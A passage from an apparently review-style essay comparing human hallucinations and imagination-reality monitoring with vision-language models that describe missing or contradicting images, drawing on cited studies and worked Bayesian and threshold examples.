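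Going along with the user's presupposition is a less convincing explanation of the rest. Someone asked about an X-ray they haven't received will normally ask for it, so cooperation does not require accepting the presupposition. The models in the study by Lan and colleagues could answer "unknown" but rarely did when the picture was missing. Many responses on Phantom-0 also went beyond accepting the user's premise by citing "the image provided" as evidence for details that the question had not mentioned. Even if a model is only following the presupposition, the user still receives a false report of what an image contains, and knowing the reason would not make it safer for a doctor to rely on that report.

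The objection does expose a difference between the evidence from patients and the evidence from models. Examiners ask patients leading questions too, such as what they think of the doctor's tie, but Anton patients also show that they believe they can see when nobody has suggested it. The man who tripped over his furniture, for example, kept asking for the keys to his truck. Phantom-0 contains only questions that presuppose an image. A neutral question, such as whether the message includes an image, would help to distinguish the possibilities. A model that correctly answered no, but described the image when asked a leading question, would have the information that its input was missing and fail to use it, whereas a model that answered yes would fail in a way closer to the patients.

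## Filling gaps from expectation

If a model doesn't detect that an image is missing, it won't report the problem, but that doesn't explain why it describes a licence plate or a melanoma. Such details probably come from the model's expectations. Many neuroscientists explain human hallucinations similarly, arguing that everyone perceives by combining sensory evidence with expectation and that people hallucinate when expectation has too much influence.

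This account predicts how errors change as the evidence becomes clearer or the expectation stronger, and researchers have tested these predictions in people and models. A separate question is whether it also explains why someone fails to recognise that a perception came from expectation.

### Weighing evidence against expectation

Modern computational models of perception typically use Bayes' rule, as Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, explains. With only two possibilities, the rule is simplest in terms of odds. Suppose a picture shows an animal with five legs, and an observer has to decide whether it has four or five:

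P(four | image) / P(five | image) = [P(image | four) / P(image | five)] × [P(four) / P(five)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, or how much more likely four legs were than five before the observer looked. The fraction in front of it measures how much better four legs would explain the image than five. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, which combine expectation and evidence.

Suppose the prior odds are 20 to 1 for four legs, and a slightly blurred image favours five by 8 to 1. The posterior odds are 20 × 1/8, or 2.5 to 1 for four legs, so the observer wrongly answers four even though the image favoured five. If a clearer image favours five by 100 to 1, the posterior odds are 20 × 1/100 = 1/5, or 5 to 1 for five legs, and the observer answers correctly.

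Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the prior contributes about 3.0 units towards four legs, while the blurred image contributes 2.1 towards five and the clear one 4.6. Researchers have tested this additive form in models.

The observer reasoned correctly about the blurred image. If the prior odds are accurate, four legs is the best guess, and the observer should be about 71% confident in it. Giving the prior too much weight would be a malfunction. If the observer counted the prior twice, its odds would become 400 to 1, and the observer would still favor four legs by 4 to 1 after seeing the clear image. Giving the evidence too little weight has a similar effect. At half its proper weight, the clear image would count for only 10 to 1, and the observer would favor four legs by 2 to 1. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes both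 imbalances as possible causes of hallucination. A wrong answer alone cannot show which imbalance occurred, or whether either did.

### Hearing tones that nobody played

In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) tested whether people who hallucinate give expectation more weight. Participants saw a checkerboard and listened for a tone in white noise. At first the tone was usually present and just loud enough for them to detect, which trained them to expect it. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the checkerboard increasingly appeared with a fainter tone or none at all. The researchers counted any report of a tone when there was none as a conditioned hallucination.

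The 59 participants belonged to four groups, which let the researchers separate hearing voices from being ill.

| | Heard voices daily | Did not hear voices |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed psychotic illness | 15 | 14 |
| No diagnosis | 15 | 15 |

All four groups sometimes reported hearing tones that were not played, but the people who heard voices did so more often and with more confidence, whether or not they had a diagnosis. The groups detected tones at their hearing threshold at similar rates, and differed only when the tone was absent or very faint. Brain scans suggest that the false reports were more than guesses, because regions that respond to real tones were more active during them than when participants correctly said there was no tone.

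Powers and colleagues then fitted a learning model to the answers. One parameter, ν, is the weight of expectation relative to evidence, so values above 1 mean that expectation has more weight. ν was higher in people who heard voices, again regardless of diagnosis. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations*, a review, reports that people at high clinical risk of psychosis also have stronger conditioned hallucinations.

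The results for self-monitoring were mixed. People who heard voices needed less evidence before reporting a tone, which Powers and colleagues note may reflect poor reality monitoring. But the groups did not differ significantly in metacognitive sensitivity, which measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. With about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, although in the same sample the weight of the prior clearly distinguished people who heard voices from those who did not.

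### Objections to a single strong-prior account

A tone is much simpler than a voice or a visual scene, and other studies cast doubt on whether one kind of strong prior underlies all hallucinations. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) describes conflicting results. In experiments with conditioned hallucinations, hallucination-prone people consistently give more weight to expectations learned during the task. Some speech experiments instead suggest that they generally expect to hear speech in noise, but are no more sensitive than others to expectations that the experimenter induces. A person could therefore have a strong prior of one kind and an ordinary one of another, so "strong priors" is too vague to be a complete explanation.

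Phantom perceptions also occur in people who are not hallucinating in the clinical sense. In synaesthesia, for example, seeing a number may evoke a colour. Del Rio, Kafadar and colleagues (2024) gave 66 people with synaesthesia a version of the checkerboard task and concluded, in the words of their title, that "the mechanisms underlying conditioning of phantom percepts differ between those with hallucinations and synesthesia".

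Gershman raises a more basic problem for the strong-prior account, using an example from Ramachandran and Hirstein. A person standing in a bathroom may be certain that the wallpaper continues behind their head, but does not experience seeing it there. They do experience seeing detailed wallpaper at the edge of their vision, where their eyes deliver little detail. How real something seems therefore cannot depend only on how strongly the person believes it. Gershman proposes that one brain process generates perceptual content and another classifies it as real or not, so either can fail without the other. He calls his discussion of this idea speculative, but the wallpaper example remains a problem even if his proposal is wrong.

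### Trusting what the brain fills in

People fill in gaps in their vision all the time without hallucinating. *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues, 2017) tested how far people trust what the brain supplies at the blind spot.

Participants saw two striped discs, one on each side, and had to choose the one with unbroken stripes. Some discs had a small central patch with stripes running at right angles to the rest. Shutter glasses showed each disc to only one eye, so the researchers could place a disc's centre in that eye's blind spot. The brain then filled the centre with stripes that matched the surroundings, and the participant could not see whether there was a patch.

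In the first experiment, participants chose correctly 98.8% of the time when one disc had a visible patch. In the critical trials both discs looked unbroken, but only the one over the blind spot could be hiding a patch, so the other was the safer choice. The researchers expected participants to choose the safer disc or show no preference. Instead, across four experiments combined, participants were 13.8% more likely to choose the blind-spot disc. The preference was stronger at the blind spot than at nearby locations. In a fifth experiment, the researchers asked for the disc with the patch, and participants favoured the disc outside the blind spot. They were evidently treating the filled-in disc as the better example of unbroken stripes, rather than preferring its location.

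Ehinger and colleagues suggest that the brain predicts the missing stripes and receives no signal from the blind spot that could contradict the prediction, so the filled-in stripes seem less noisy than real ones. They call this explanation vague and speculative, but it resembles Michel and colleagues' proposal that people assume their vision is working until an error signal arrives. The preference shows that participants' brains had some information about which disc lay over the blind spot, but participants did not use it to discount that disc. However, the effect is modest, and choosing one disc over another is not the same as reporting high confidence in it.

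*Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* reports similar overconfidence in dim light, when the centre of the retina cannot detect anything and the brain fills in the gap. But people don't trust everything they fill in. Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2026), in *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, tested gaps that participants could see. In one experiment, 55 people judged whether the middle of a line continued straight or turned at right angles. They said it continued 66% of the time when a disc covered the middle and 34% of the time when there was an open gap, which suggests that they were mentally completing the covered lines.

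Completing a line did not make participants confident about it. Asked which of two judgements they were surer of, they chose a fully visible line over an incomplete one more than 90% of the time. They had no preference between lines with an open gap and lines with a covered one. Low confidence was appropriate, because only the fully visible line contained the information they needed. Baykan and colleagues conclude that confidence depends on whether people are aware of the gap. People notice the gap when a disc covers part of a line, but not when it falls in their blind spot.

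### How lost vision produces hallucinations

Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people usually know that their hallucinations are unreal, shows filling-in on a much larger scale. According to *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, the most widely accepted explanation is that losing visual input makes the visual cortex overactive. Overactivity alone might produce only flashes or noise. Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, used a neural network to test whether it could also produce complete objects.

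The network, a deep Boltzmann machine, learns to generate images like the ones in its training data. Its units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the units connected to them. It has three hidden layers above a layer that holds the input image. One version learned simple shapes and another learned handwritten digits, each from 60,000 images.

After training, the researchers let each unit adjust its excitability to keep its average activity near its usual level, as real neurons do:

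change in bᵢ = η × (usual activity of unit i − current activity of unit i)

Here bᵢ sets how easily unit i switches on, and η sets how fast it adapts. The connection strengths, which hold most of what the network has learned, stayed the same.

This adjustment helped when the input was damaged but still informative. Blacking out 65% of the pixels reduced the network's activity, and the objects could no longer be identified well from its internal states. As the units adapted, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

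With completely blank input, the same process produced hallucinations. After a silent period, the internal states suddenly began to represent digits or shapes from the training data. Patients who lose their sight abruptly may also go hours or days before their first hallucination. The network reproduced several other features of the syndrome:

- When the researchers blanked only the top half of the image, the hallucinations appeared there, and were mostly small shapes that fitted the space. Some patients likewise hallucinate only in the damaged part of their visual field.
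- When the researchers reduced the influence of the lower layers on the higher ones, to imitate drowsiness, hallucinations began after less adaptation. Patients often hallucinate when they are drowsy.
- When the researchers temporarily silenced the first hidden layer of a network that was already hallucinating, the hallucinations stopped. Magnetic stimulation that was thought to suppress early visual areas had the same effect in one patient.

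Hallucinations could even displace real input. After the network had received an unchanging image for long enough, it began to represent other objects. A modest increase in the influence of the input restored the correct image, so the visual information had still been available.

Reichert and colleagues say that these hallucinations could be described, at a high level, as the result of overly strong priors. But this description leaves out the cause, which is how neurons compensate for lost input. They doubt that the same mechanism explains hallucinations in schizophrenia or Lewy body dementia. Altieri and Battaglini treat lost input, overactive neurons and mistaken inference as complementary levels of one explanation of Charles Bonnet syndrome. This seems reasonable, but it does not extend the explanation to other conditions.

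The network is less informative about why patients know that their hallucinations are unreal. Reichert and colleagues argue that only neurons deprived of visual input adapt, which leaves the areas responsible for reasoning unaffected. This is plausible, but the simulation does not test it, because the network has no component that judges whether its contents are real. Definitions of the syndrome usually include this insight, so a patient who believed in the hallucinations might receive a different diagnosis. Cases of the syndrome therefore cannot show how often insight survives, but they do show that the brain can fill in whole scenes without the person believing they are real.

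### Models given conflicting text and images

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested the additive form of Bayes' rule on four open models. They gave each model a question with a passage that supported one answer and an image that supported another, such as a passage describing a grey sky and a photograph showing a blue one. For each of 2,765 such conflicts, they blurred the image and replaced words in the passage with random ones, to varying degrees. Degrading either source shifted the models towards the answer the other source supported. Similarly, when people's senses conflict, they rely less on vision as it becomes less reliable.

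To predict these preferences, the researchers used the following formula:

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

The score s is the log-odds of the passage's answer over the image's answer when the model has both the passage and the image. The prior π₀ is the same log-odds when the model has only the question. The evidence terms e_T and e_V are how much the log-odds change from π₀ when the model is given the passage alone or the image alone. The weights β_T and β_V would both equal 1 if the model treated the two sources as independent and combined their evidence without bias.

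The researchers fitted the weights using cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted cases where both were. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in the scores of three models, and 69% for Gemma 3. It did much better than a rule that followed whichever source gave the more confident answer. The weights also predicted responses to new kinds of damage, such as blacking out parts of the image, almost as well as weights fitted to those cases.

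The formula also explains how a model can follow the text even if it gives images more weight. With undamaged inputs, the passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images, probably because they stated the answer outright. Qwen3.5 gave visual evidence more weight on all three sets of questions, but still leaned towards the text on one of them because the passages supplied so much more evidence. As in the five-legs example, a wrong answer does not by itself show that the weighting is biased.

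These results, however, concern a passage in the prompt, not an expectation learned in training. Barua and colleagues measured the models' priors but did not vary them. Their formula also cannot test a conflict between an image and a prior alone. It defines e_V as the change that the image makes, so with no passage, the prior plus e_V equals the observed score by definition.

### Models whose expectations conflict with an image

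Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested learned expectations directly with pictures that contradict them, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. They tested 11 open models with eight different designs. For each model, they included only pictures for which it preferred the expected answer when it had no image, which left about 400 per model in the main set. Given the undamaged pictures, the models favoured the answer the image supported in 64% to 82% of cases, and the expected answer in the rest.

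The researchers then added blur or noise and fitted this equation:

log-odds of the image's answer = a × log(clarity) − b × prior strength + c

Prior strength is the model's preference for the expected answer without the image. The weights a and b were both positive and statistically distinguishable from zero in 10 of the 11 models; in Gemma 3, the effect of prior strength was uncertain. The two effects were additive, with no detectable interaction. In the seven analyses with a fixed image size, the strongest blur reduced how often the models followed the image by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. In three models, the researchers also added words to the prompt to strengthen or weaken the expectation, and the answers changed as the equation predicted. Clarity affected answers in the same direction in three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet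 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

However, although Vankadaru and DuTell's equation shows that clarity and prior strength both matter, together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in which answer a model gave, so the equation predicts single answers poorly. This is consistent with the much better predictions of Barua and colleagues, who measured how strongly each image affected the model. Vankadaru and DuTell used only the amount of blur or noise, which doesn't distinguish an obvious eagle from a barely visible one.

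The evidence for the correct answer came mostly from the unexpected object. In nearly all the models, damaging the object reduced support for that answer more than damaging the rest of the picture did. In heavily blurred pictures, restoring only the object made the nine models tested follow the image 10 to 35 percentage points more often. But sharpening the object in an already clear picture did not help any of them. According to the researchers, the evidence from a clear object already affects the answer, so the remaining errors depend on what happens inside the model.

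About 53% to 74% of the way through the model's layers, the effect of the object moves from the image tokens to the position where the answer begins. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, carry some of this effect. Vankadaru and DuTell used half of the pictures to find the 20 heads that contributed most to the answer that followed the image. On the other half, they replaced those heads' outputs with their averages. In seven of the eight designs, this reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. In Gemma 3, the selected heads had little effect.

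Strengthening the same heads had limited success. The researchers tripled each head's deviation from its average output, which recovered the correct answer for 12% to 33% of the pictures that the models had answered from expectation. On a second set of pictures, strengthening the selected heads worked better than strengthening random ones in only five of nine models, and it made more correct answers wrong than the researchers had set as acceptable.

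The paper does not establish why amplification recovers so little, but the removal experiment suggests that much of the visual evidence does not pass through the 20 heads. For every picture in the test, the model preferred the expected answer when it was not shown the image. If the 20 heads carried all of the visual evidence, removing their contribution should therefore have reversed nearly every answer that followed the image, but it reversed at most a quarter.

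In the five-legs example, the blurred image contributed 2.1 units towards five legs, against 3.0 from the prior towards four. If the selected heads carried a fifth of the image's contribution, tripling that part would raise the total to 2.9, and the model would still answer four. Amplification also cannot help when the heads carry little evidence for the correct answer, and it could make errors more likely when they carry evidence for a wrong one.

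Models used the same pathway when they made these errors as when the image agreed with their expectation, so there is no obvious faulty component to switch off. The errors seem to arise from the ordinary way models combine images with what they have learned.

### What a strong prior leaves unexplained

People and models both rely more on expectation when the evidence is weaker. In the models and in Reichert and colleagues' simulation, restoring or strengthening the input can reverse the resulting errors. People and models are less alike in how expectation gains too much influence. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, neurons are thought to adapt to lost input over hours or days. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, and it can describe an absent image on the first request. Its errors are closer to an ordinary misjudgement of a blurred picture than to the slow compensation in the syndrome.

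Even if people and models weighed expectation against visual evidence in exactly the same way, that would not explain a failure of self-monitoring. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome can see elaborate scenes while knowing they aren't real, and Baykan and colleagues' participants completed the covered lines without trusting the result. Expectation can supply the content of a false perception, but something else must determine whether the person accepts it.

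A strong prior is also a poor explanation for some of the errors that models make when no image is present. It could explain a confident claim that an animal has four legs, since the odds without an image would still be 20 to 1. But no particular licence plate is likely in advance, so a model that followed Bayes' rule should have almost no confidence in any one of them. The models that disagreed about Asadi and colleagues' missing astronomical photograph probably had little reason to prefer any particular object either. On some tests, expectation helps little with most questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that six open models answered only 1% to 9% of the questions correctly without the images. When the prior is weak and there is no visual evidence, weighing the two gives no reason for a definite answer, so a learned habit of answering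 is a better explanation.

The observer of the blurred animal ended with odds of 2.5 to 1 for four legs because a strong expectation outweighed contrary evidence. Another observer could reach the same odds from a mild expectation alone, without seeing an image. Neither could tell from the odds whether an image had contributed. To monitor this, they would need to keep a separate record of where the support for their answer came from, or work it out from other clues, as some people with Charles Bonnet syndrome seem to do when they reflect on a hallucination.

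## Judging whether a present signal came from outside

*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) traces the difficulty of knowing where a signal came from to how people use imagination. Someone buying a couch may picture it turning in the doorway to see whether it will fit. The picture is useful only if it draws on what they have learned from watching real objects move, but it should not leave them believing the couch is already indoors.

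### Ways of keeping imagination apart from sight

A brain with a separate system for imagination would never confuse imagination with perception. But that system would need its own copy of everything the visual system has learned about how objects look and move, which would be very inefficient. Copying only the scene would take fewer resources, but it would not work. Dijkstra and colleagues compare it to photographing the screen of a video game, which records the state of the game but can't be used to find out what happens next.

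The remaining option is to reuse the perceptual system for imagination, and brain scans and single-cell recordings indicate that people do this. Reusing it makes the predictions as accurate as the person's knowledge allows. But activity in that system could mean either that a couch is there or that the person is imagining one.

The brain could still tell these cases apart if imagination used only part of the system. A person imagining whether a couch would fit needs its shape but not its colour, so colour could be a sign of a real couch. But other tasks need fine detail. After food poisoning, for instance, recalling exactly how the meal looked and tasted helps a person avoid similar food. People may also picture the couch's colour even when they don't need it.

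The brain might distinguish imagination from perception by an extra signal that only imagination carries. One candidate is top-down control, the influence of a person's intentions on their sensory activity. But images sometimes come to mind unintentionally, and people also exert top-down control over perception when they pay attention to something. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain has to weigh several imperfect cues, including richness of detail and degree of control, possibly in the prefrontal circuits that support metacognition.

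They argue convincingly that top-down control is not a perfect marker of a signal's source, but it is the only extra signal they examine. Another could still mark the source reliably.

### The Perky effect

An old experiment seemed to show that people judge whether a signal is imagined by whether they intended to imagine it. In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a particular spot on a wall while a hidden lantern projected dim pictures of the same objects there. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) reports that none of the participants noticed the pictures. One explanation participants gave was that "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real".

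Later results were mixed. Gershman cites a 1970 study in which Segal and Fusella found that people were worse at detecting a faint stimulus while imagining something, particularly if the real and imagined stimuli involved the same sense. Quanta Magazine's *Is it real or imagined?* (2023) reports that some attempts to replicate Perky's result failed, and that repeated trials made the results harder to interpret. Once participants realise that a real picture may appear, they start looking for one, which changes the judgement the experimenter wanted to measure.

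### One critical trial per person

Dijkstra and Fleming avoided this problem by giving each person only one trial with a real stimulus. Online participants watched moving visual noise, imagined stripes tilted to the left or right, and rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, without warning, real stripes gradually appeared in the noise until they were just detectable. For some participants the real stripes matched the imagined ones, and for others the two were at right angles. The researchers then asked whether there had been stripes on the screen or only noise.

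This design let them compare three accounts. In the table, X is the signal from the screen, V is the signal from imagery, and α is the weight of X.

| Account | Evidence that the stripes are real | Vividness of imagery | Prediction when real and imagined stripes match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | X | V | Imagery makes no difference to the judgement |
| Perky effect | αX − V | V | Fewer people answer "real", and those who do have weaker imagery |
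| Mixed signals | αX + V | αX + V | More people answer "real", and those who do report more vivid imagery |

The final analysis included 272 people, and the results fitted the mixed-signal account. They were the opposite of what the Perky effect would have produced. Among people who imagined matching stripes, 41% judged the real stripes to be real, compared with 25% of those who imagined stripes at right angles. In the matching group, people who judged the stripes real rated the vividness of their imagery on that trial at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.16 for those who answered that there was only noise.

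The difference between 41% and 25% reflects both imagery strengthening a real signal and people mistaking imagined stripes for real ones. Dijkstra and Fleming excluded 36 people who reported stripes with the wrong tilt. When the real and imagined stripes were at right angles, the wrong tilt was the imagined one, so the 25% leaves out anyone who mistook imagined stripes for real ones. The 41% includes such people because the tilt they imagined matched the one on the screen. Both effects involve mixing real and imagined signals, so the difference still counts against the idea that the signals stay separate.

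The researchers ran a second experiment with no stripes on the screen, to rule out the possibility that participants had noticed the real stripes and mistakenly rated those instead of their imagery. They recruited until 40 usable participants had reported stripes that were not there, which gave a final sample of 339. Those who reported stripes rated the vividness of their imagery at 2.8 on average and the rest rated it at 2.29, so the link between vividness and reality judgements does not depend on that mistake.

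If imagery simply adds to the signal from the screen, people with generally vivid imagery should answer "real" more often in both experiments. They did in the second, but in the first, among people who imagined matching stripes, those who correctly recognised the real ones had reported less vivid imagery on the earlier trials than those who did not (an average of 2.11 compared with 2.48). Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to choose a threshold that separates imagination from reality. That could produce errors in both directions, but it means that the threshold cannot be the same for everyone.

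### A threshold for reality

In the mixed-signal account, a person answers "real" whenever the total signal is strong enough:

s = p + v + ε, and the answer is "real" if s > c

Here p is the strength of the perceived signal, v is the strength of the imagined one, ε is random noise and c is the reality threshold. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of answering "real" is

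P("real") = Φ(p + v − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and nothing is on the screen, so p is 0. The noise then has to make up the difference between the imagery and the threshold.

| Strength of imagery, v | Amount the noise must add | False "real" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 1.5 | 7% |
| 0.5 | more than 1.0 | 16% |
| 1.2 | more than 0.3 | 38% |

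A real signal of strength 1.2 with no imagery would also produce "real" answers 38% of the time. The answer depends only on the combined strength of the real signal and imagery, so the person cannot use strength to tell the two situations apart. In daily life this rarely causes trouble because imagery is usually much weaker than sight.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes people miss more real signals. With a threshold of 2.5, imagery of strength 1.2 would be mistaken for a real signal only 10% of the time. But a person with no imagery would miss a real signal of strength 2 in 69% of cases, up from 31%.

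The best threshold therefore depends on how likely a real stimulus is, which is one way prior expectation can influence the judgement. Dijkstra and Fleming use this to explain Perky's result. Few people in 1910 would have suspected a hidden projector, so her participants may have needed a great deal of evidence before they believed that a picture was real. As projected images became common, thresholds may have fallen and the effect faded. Dijkstra and Fleming also consider the possibility that her small experiment produced a false positive. The threshold explanation is plausible, but nobody can now measure her participants' thresholds.

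A person may confuse imagination with reality because their imagery is strong or because their threshold is low. The rate of false "real" answers is 38% with strong imagery of 1.2 and a threshold of 1.5, and it is the same with ordinary imagery of 0.5 and a low threshold of 0.8. The woman who saw an exercise book instead of a comb could have had either problem. An examiner would need to vary the strength of a real stimulus to tell which, and this is impossible in someone completely blind.

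The model needs an addition to explain Charles Bonnet syndrome. Such vivid hallucinations should exceed any normal threshold and convince people that they are real, but Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, cite the syndrome and lucid dreaming as cases in which something seems real but the person knows it isn't. The threshold may determine whether an experience seems real, while knowledge of the situation determines whether the person believes it.

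### Where the brain might make the comparison

If imagery and perception contribute to one signal, activity in the same brain areas should vary with the strength of both. Dijkstra and Fleming reanalysed scans of 35 people who had rated the vividness of imagined pictures and the visibility of briefly shown ones. Activity in three frontal and insular areas correlated with both ratings. A classifier trained to distinguish high ratings from low ones in one task was also 52% to 53% accurate in the other, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

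Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, people in a scanner watched a screen of static that contained faint diagonal stripes half the time. They imagined stripes sloping to the left or right and then reported whether any were on the screen. They were more likely to report stripes when they were looking for the pattern they were imagining, whether or not it was on the screen.

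Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region near the temples, reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception. Its fluctuations from trial to trial predicted when participants would confuse the two. Dijkstra (2024) adds that this relationship was stronger in people who confused them more often. Imagery and perception also interacted in the early visual cortex, but activity there was unrelated to whether people judged the stripes real. The researchers think that a frontal network, including the anterior insula, compares the fusiform signal with a threshold and produces a yes-or-no decision.

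This matches the threshold model well, but the evidence is correlational. People might decide that the stripes are real and then pay more attention to them, which could increase fusiform activity. Dijkstra told Scientific American that her group plans to stimulate the region to see whether this makes things seem more or less real. Her group is also studying context, since imagining a pink elephant very vividly would probably not convince anyone that one was there.

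A rival theory, associated with the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, proposes that the brain monitors a dedicated signal for source, independent of vividness, rather than total signal strength. In *How does your brain know what's real?*, Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) looked for brain regions that might carry such a signal, as part of a project in which proponents of competing theories test them together. They used a statistical method to align the activity patterns of people seeing objects with those of people imagining them. In some regions where the patterns had differed greatly, alignment made them much more similar but did not make it easier to tell which object a person had in mind. Such a region may register whether someone is seeing or imagining, regardless of the object.

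Ekhlasi and colleagues found candidate regions in the prefrontal, parietal and left ventral occipital cortex. But seeing and imagining also differ in strength and effort, so these regions could be responding to either of those differences. The researchers present the regions as a basis for testing the theories, and it is still disputed whether the brain relies on a source signal or a strength signal.

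### Confidence does not give the error away

Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming tested whether people are less confident when they mistake imagination for sight, in two experiments with 102 and 111 participants. Participants had to detect faint stripes while imagining the same stripes, stripes at right angles to them, or nothing. After each answer, they rated their confidence from "complete guess" to "absolutely certain".

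As before, imagining the same stripes made people more likely to report them. Someone aware of this effect should have become less confident in "present" answers, since more of them would be false alarms, and more confident in "absent" answers. Someone unaware of it would base their confidence on the total signal. In the threshold example, suppose a person is highly confident whenever the total exceeds 2.5. With nothing on the screen, they would give a false, highly confident "real" answer 0.6% of the time without imagery and 10% of the time with imagery of strength 1.2.

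The results favoured a lack of awareness. In the second experiment, average confidence in "present" answers rose slightly, from 51.2 to 53.9, when people imagined matching stripes. The first experiment showed no significant change. In both experiments, Dijkstra and colleagues also estimated how far the signal had to lie above the threshold for a confident "present" and below it for a confident "absent". In their simulations, full awareness made the distance for "present" about 0.4 greater. The estimated differences were −0.07 and −0.14, with upper credible limits of 0.22 and 0.15. This is good evidence against full awareness, but it does not rule out slight awareness.

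Participants knew about the problem in a general way. After the second experiment, the researchers asked them how imagining the same stripes had affected their answers. Their average rating was 68, on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 meant a greater tendency to report stripes. But those who thought the effect was large were not significantly more prone to it, and this awareness was unrelated to their confidence on individual trials. They may have reached this view by reasoning about the task afterwards rather than by noticing the effect during it.

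Participants asked "Was there a grating on the screen?" could have been reporting either what they saw or what they believed was there. Dijkstra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had learned how a visual illusion worked made these two judgements separately. The people in that experiment took the illusion into account when judging what was on the screen, but not when judging what they saw. Their confidence followed whichever judgement they were making.

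A person can be rightly confident that a signal is strong and still be wrong about where it came from. Monitoring confidence is therefore different from monitoring source. Nakamura and Lau (2025) make this point by titling their commentary on the brain-scanning study *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*.

### A judge that learns what real input looks like

A single threshold on strength is the simplest possible judge of reality. Gershman describes a more flexible one, borrowed from a method for training neural networks. One network, the generator, produces imitations of real data. Another, the discriminator, receives both real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each is real. The two train against each other, so that the generator becomes better at producing fakes and the discriminator better at catching them. For any sample, the best possible discriminator would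 give this probability:

P(real | sample) = p_real / (p_real + p_generated)

Here p_real is how often such a sample occurs in real data, and p_generated is how often the generator produces it. The formula assumes the discriminator receives equal numbers of real and generated samples. If a certain degree of detail is nine times as common in real input as in imagination, a sample with that much detail has a 90% chance of being real. A discriminator can use any feature whose frequency differs in this way, including richness of detail and signs of mental effort, so it could do the flexible weighing that Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea call for.

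Gershman applies the idea to delusions, which in his account require both a faulty generator that produces abnormal content and a faulty discriminator that classifies it as real. People with Capgras delusion, for example, believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. One theory is that they recognise the face but lack the usual bodily response to a familiar person. Some patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex also lack this response but do not develop the delusion, in Gershman's account because their discriminator still works. He also predicts that a faulty discriminator should distort later learning, because the brain would treat imagined events as real data.

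The account has two difficulties as an explanation of reality monitoring. First, engineers train a discriminator on samples already labeled as real or generated. Gershman does not identify what would supply these labels in the brain, and he leaves open which biologically plausible learning rule could train the discriminator. A brain that already had reliable labels might not need a discriminator to recover them. Second, a perfect generator would make p_real and p_generated equal, so the discriminator would give every sample a 50% chance of being real. On this account, people can tell imagination from sight only because their imagination is imperfect. That agrees with the threshold model, but it makes source monitoring an accidental benefit of weak imagery.

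### What would correspond in a vision-language model

A vision-language model also uses one system for two purposes, producing its answer through the same layers and output whether it relies on the picture or on its language prior. However, it keeps its inputs more separate than the brain, where imagination can reach visual cortex. Image tokens have their own positions in the sequence, and in the usual design each position draws only on earlier ones. If the image comes first, nothing in the question can alter the image tokens' hidden states.

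A source label is thus available in principle, since software can identify which positions hold an image and the model's attention layers could learn to do the same. But the model selects its answer at a later position, where it combines information from the picture and the question. Vankadaru and DuTell traced the effect of an unexpected object to that position. If the model does not also carry the source label there, it cannot use the label to monitor its answer.

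The label could survive mixing at that position. In the threshold model, the signals merge into one number, and no later process can separate them. But a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so it could represent the answer along one dimension and its source along another. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain has a dedicated source signal. The same question applies to models, and probes built on image removal are one way to look for such a signal.

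The model's output keeps only part of this source information because text and image evidence add up in the log-odds of an answer, as Barua and colleagues found, much as perceived and imagined signals do in the threshold model. The other cues that people might use are also less helpful here. An invented licence plate is as detailed as one read from a photograph. A model that fills in a missing detail while answering a question has not been told to imagine anything, so there is no obvious counterpart to the intention that Perky's participants relied on.

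### Confident answers that do not depend on the relevant part of an image

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested whether the confidence of vision-language models reflects their use of an image. For each question, software located the part of the picture that the question was about, such as the spoon in "Is there a spoon in the image?", and blurred it. If the software could not find the region, it blurred the whole image. Zhang then measured how much the blur changed the probabilities of the next word:

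VSI = Σ p(word | original image) × log [p(word | original image) / p(word | blurred image)]

The sum covers every possible next word. This visual sensitivity index (VSI) is zero if the blur changes nothing. Zhang called a model insensitive to an image when the VSI was below 0.05.

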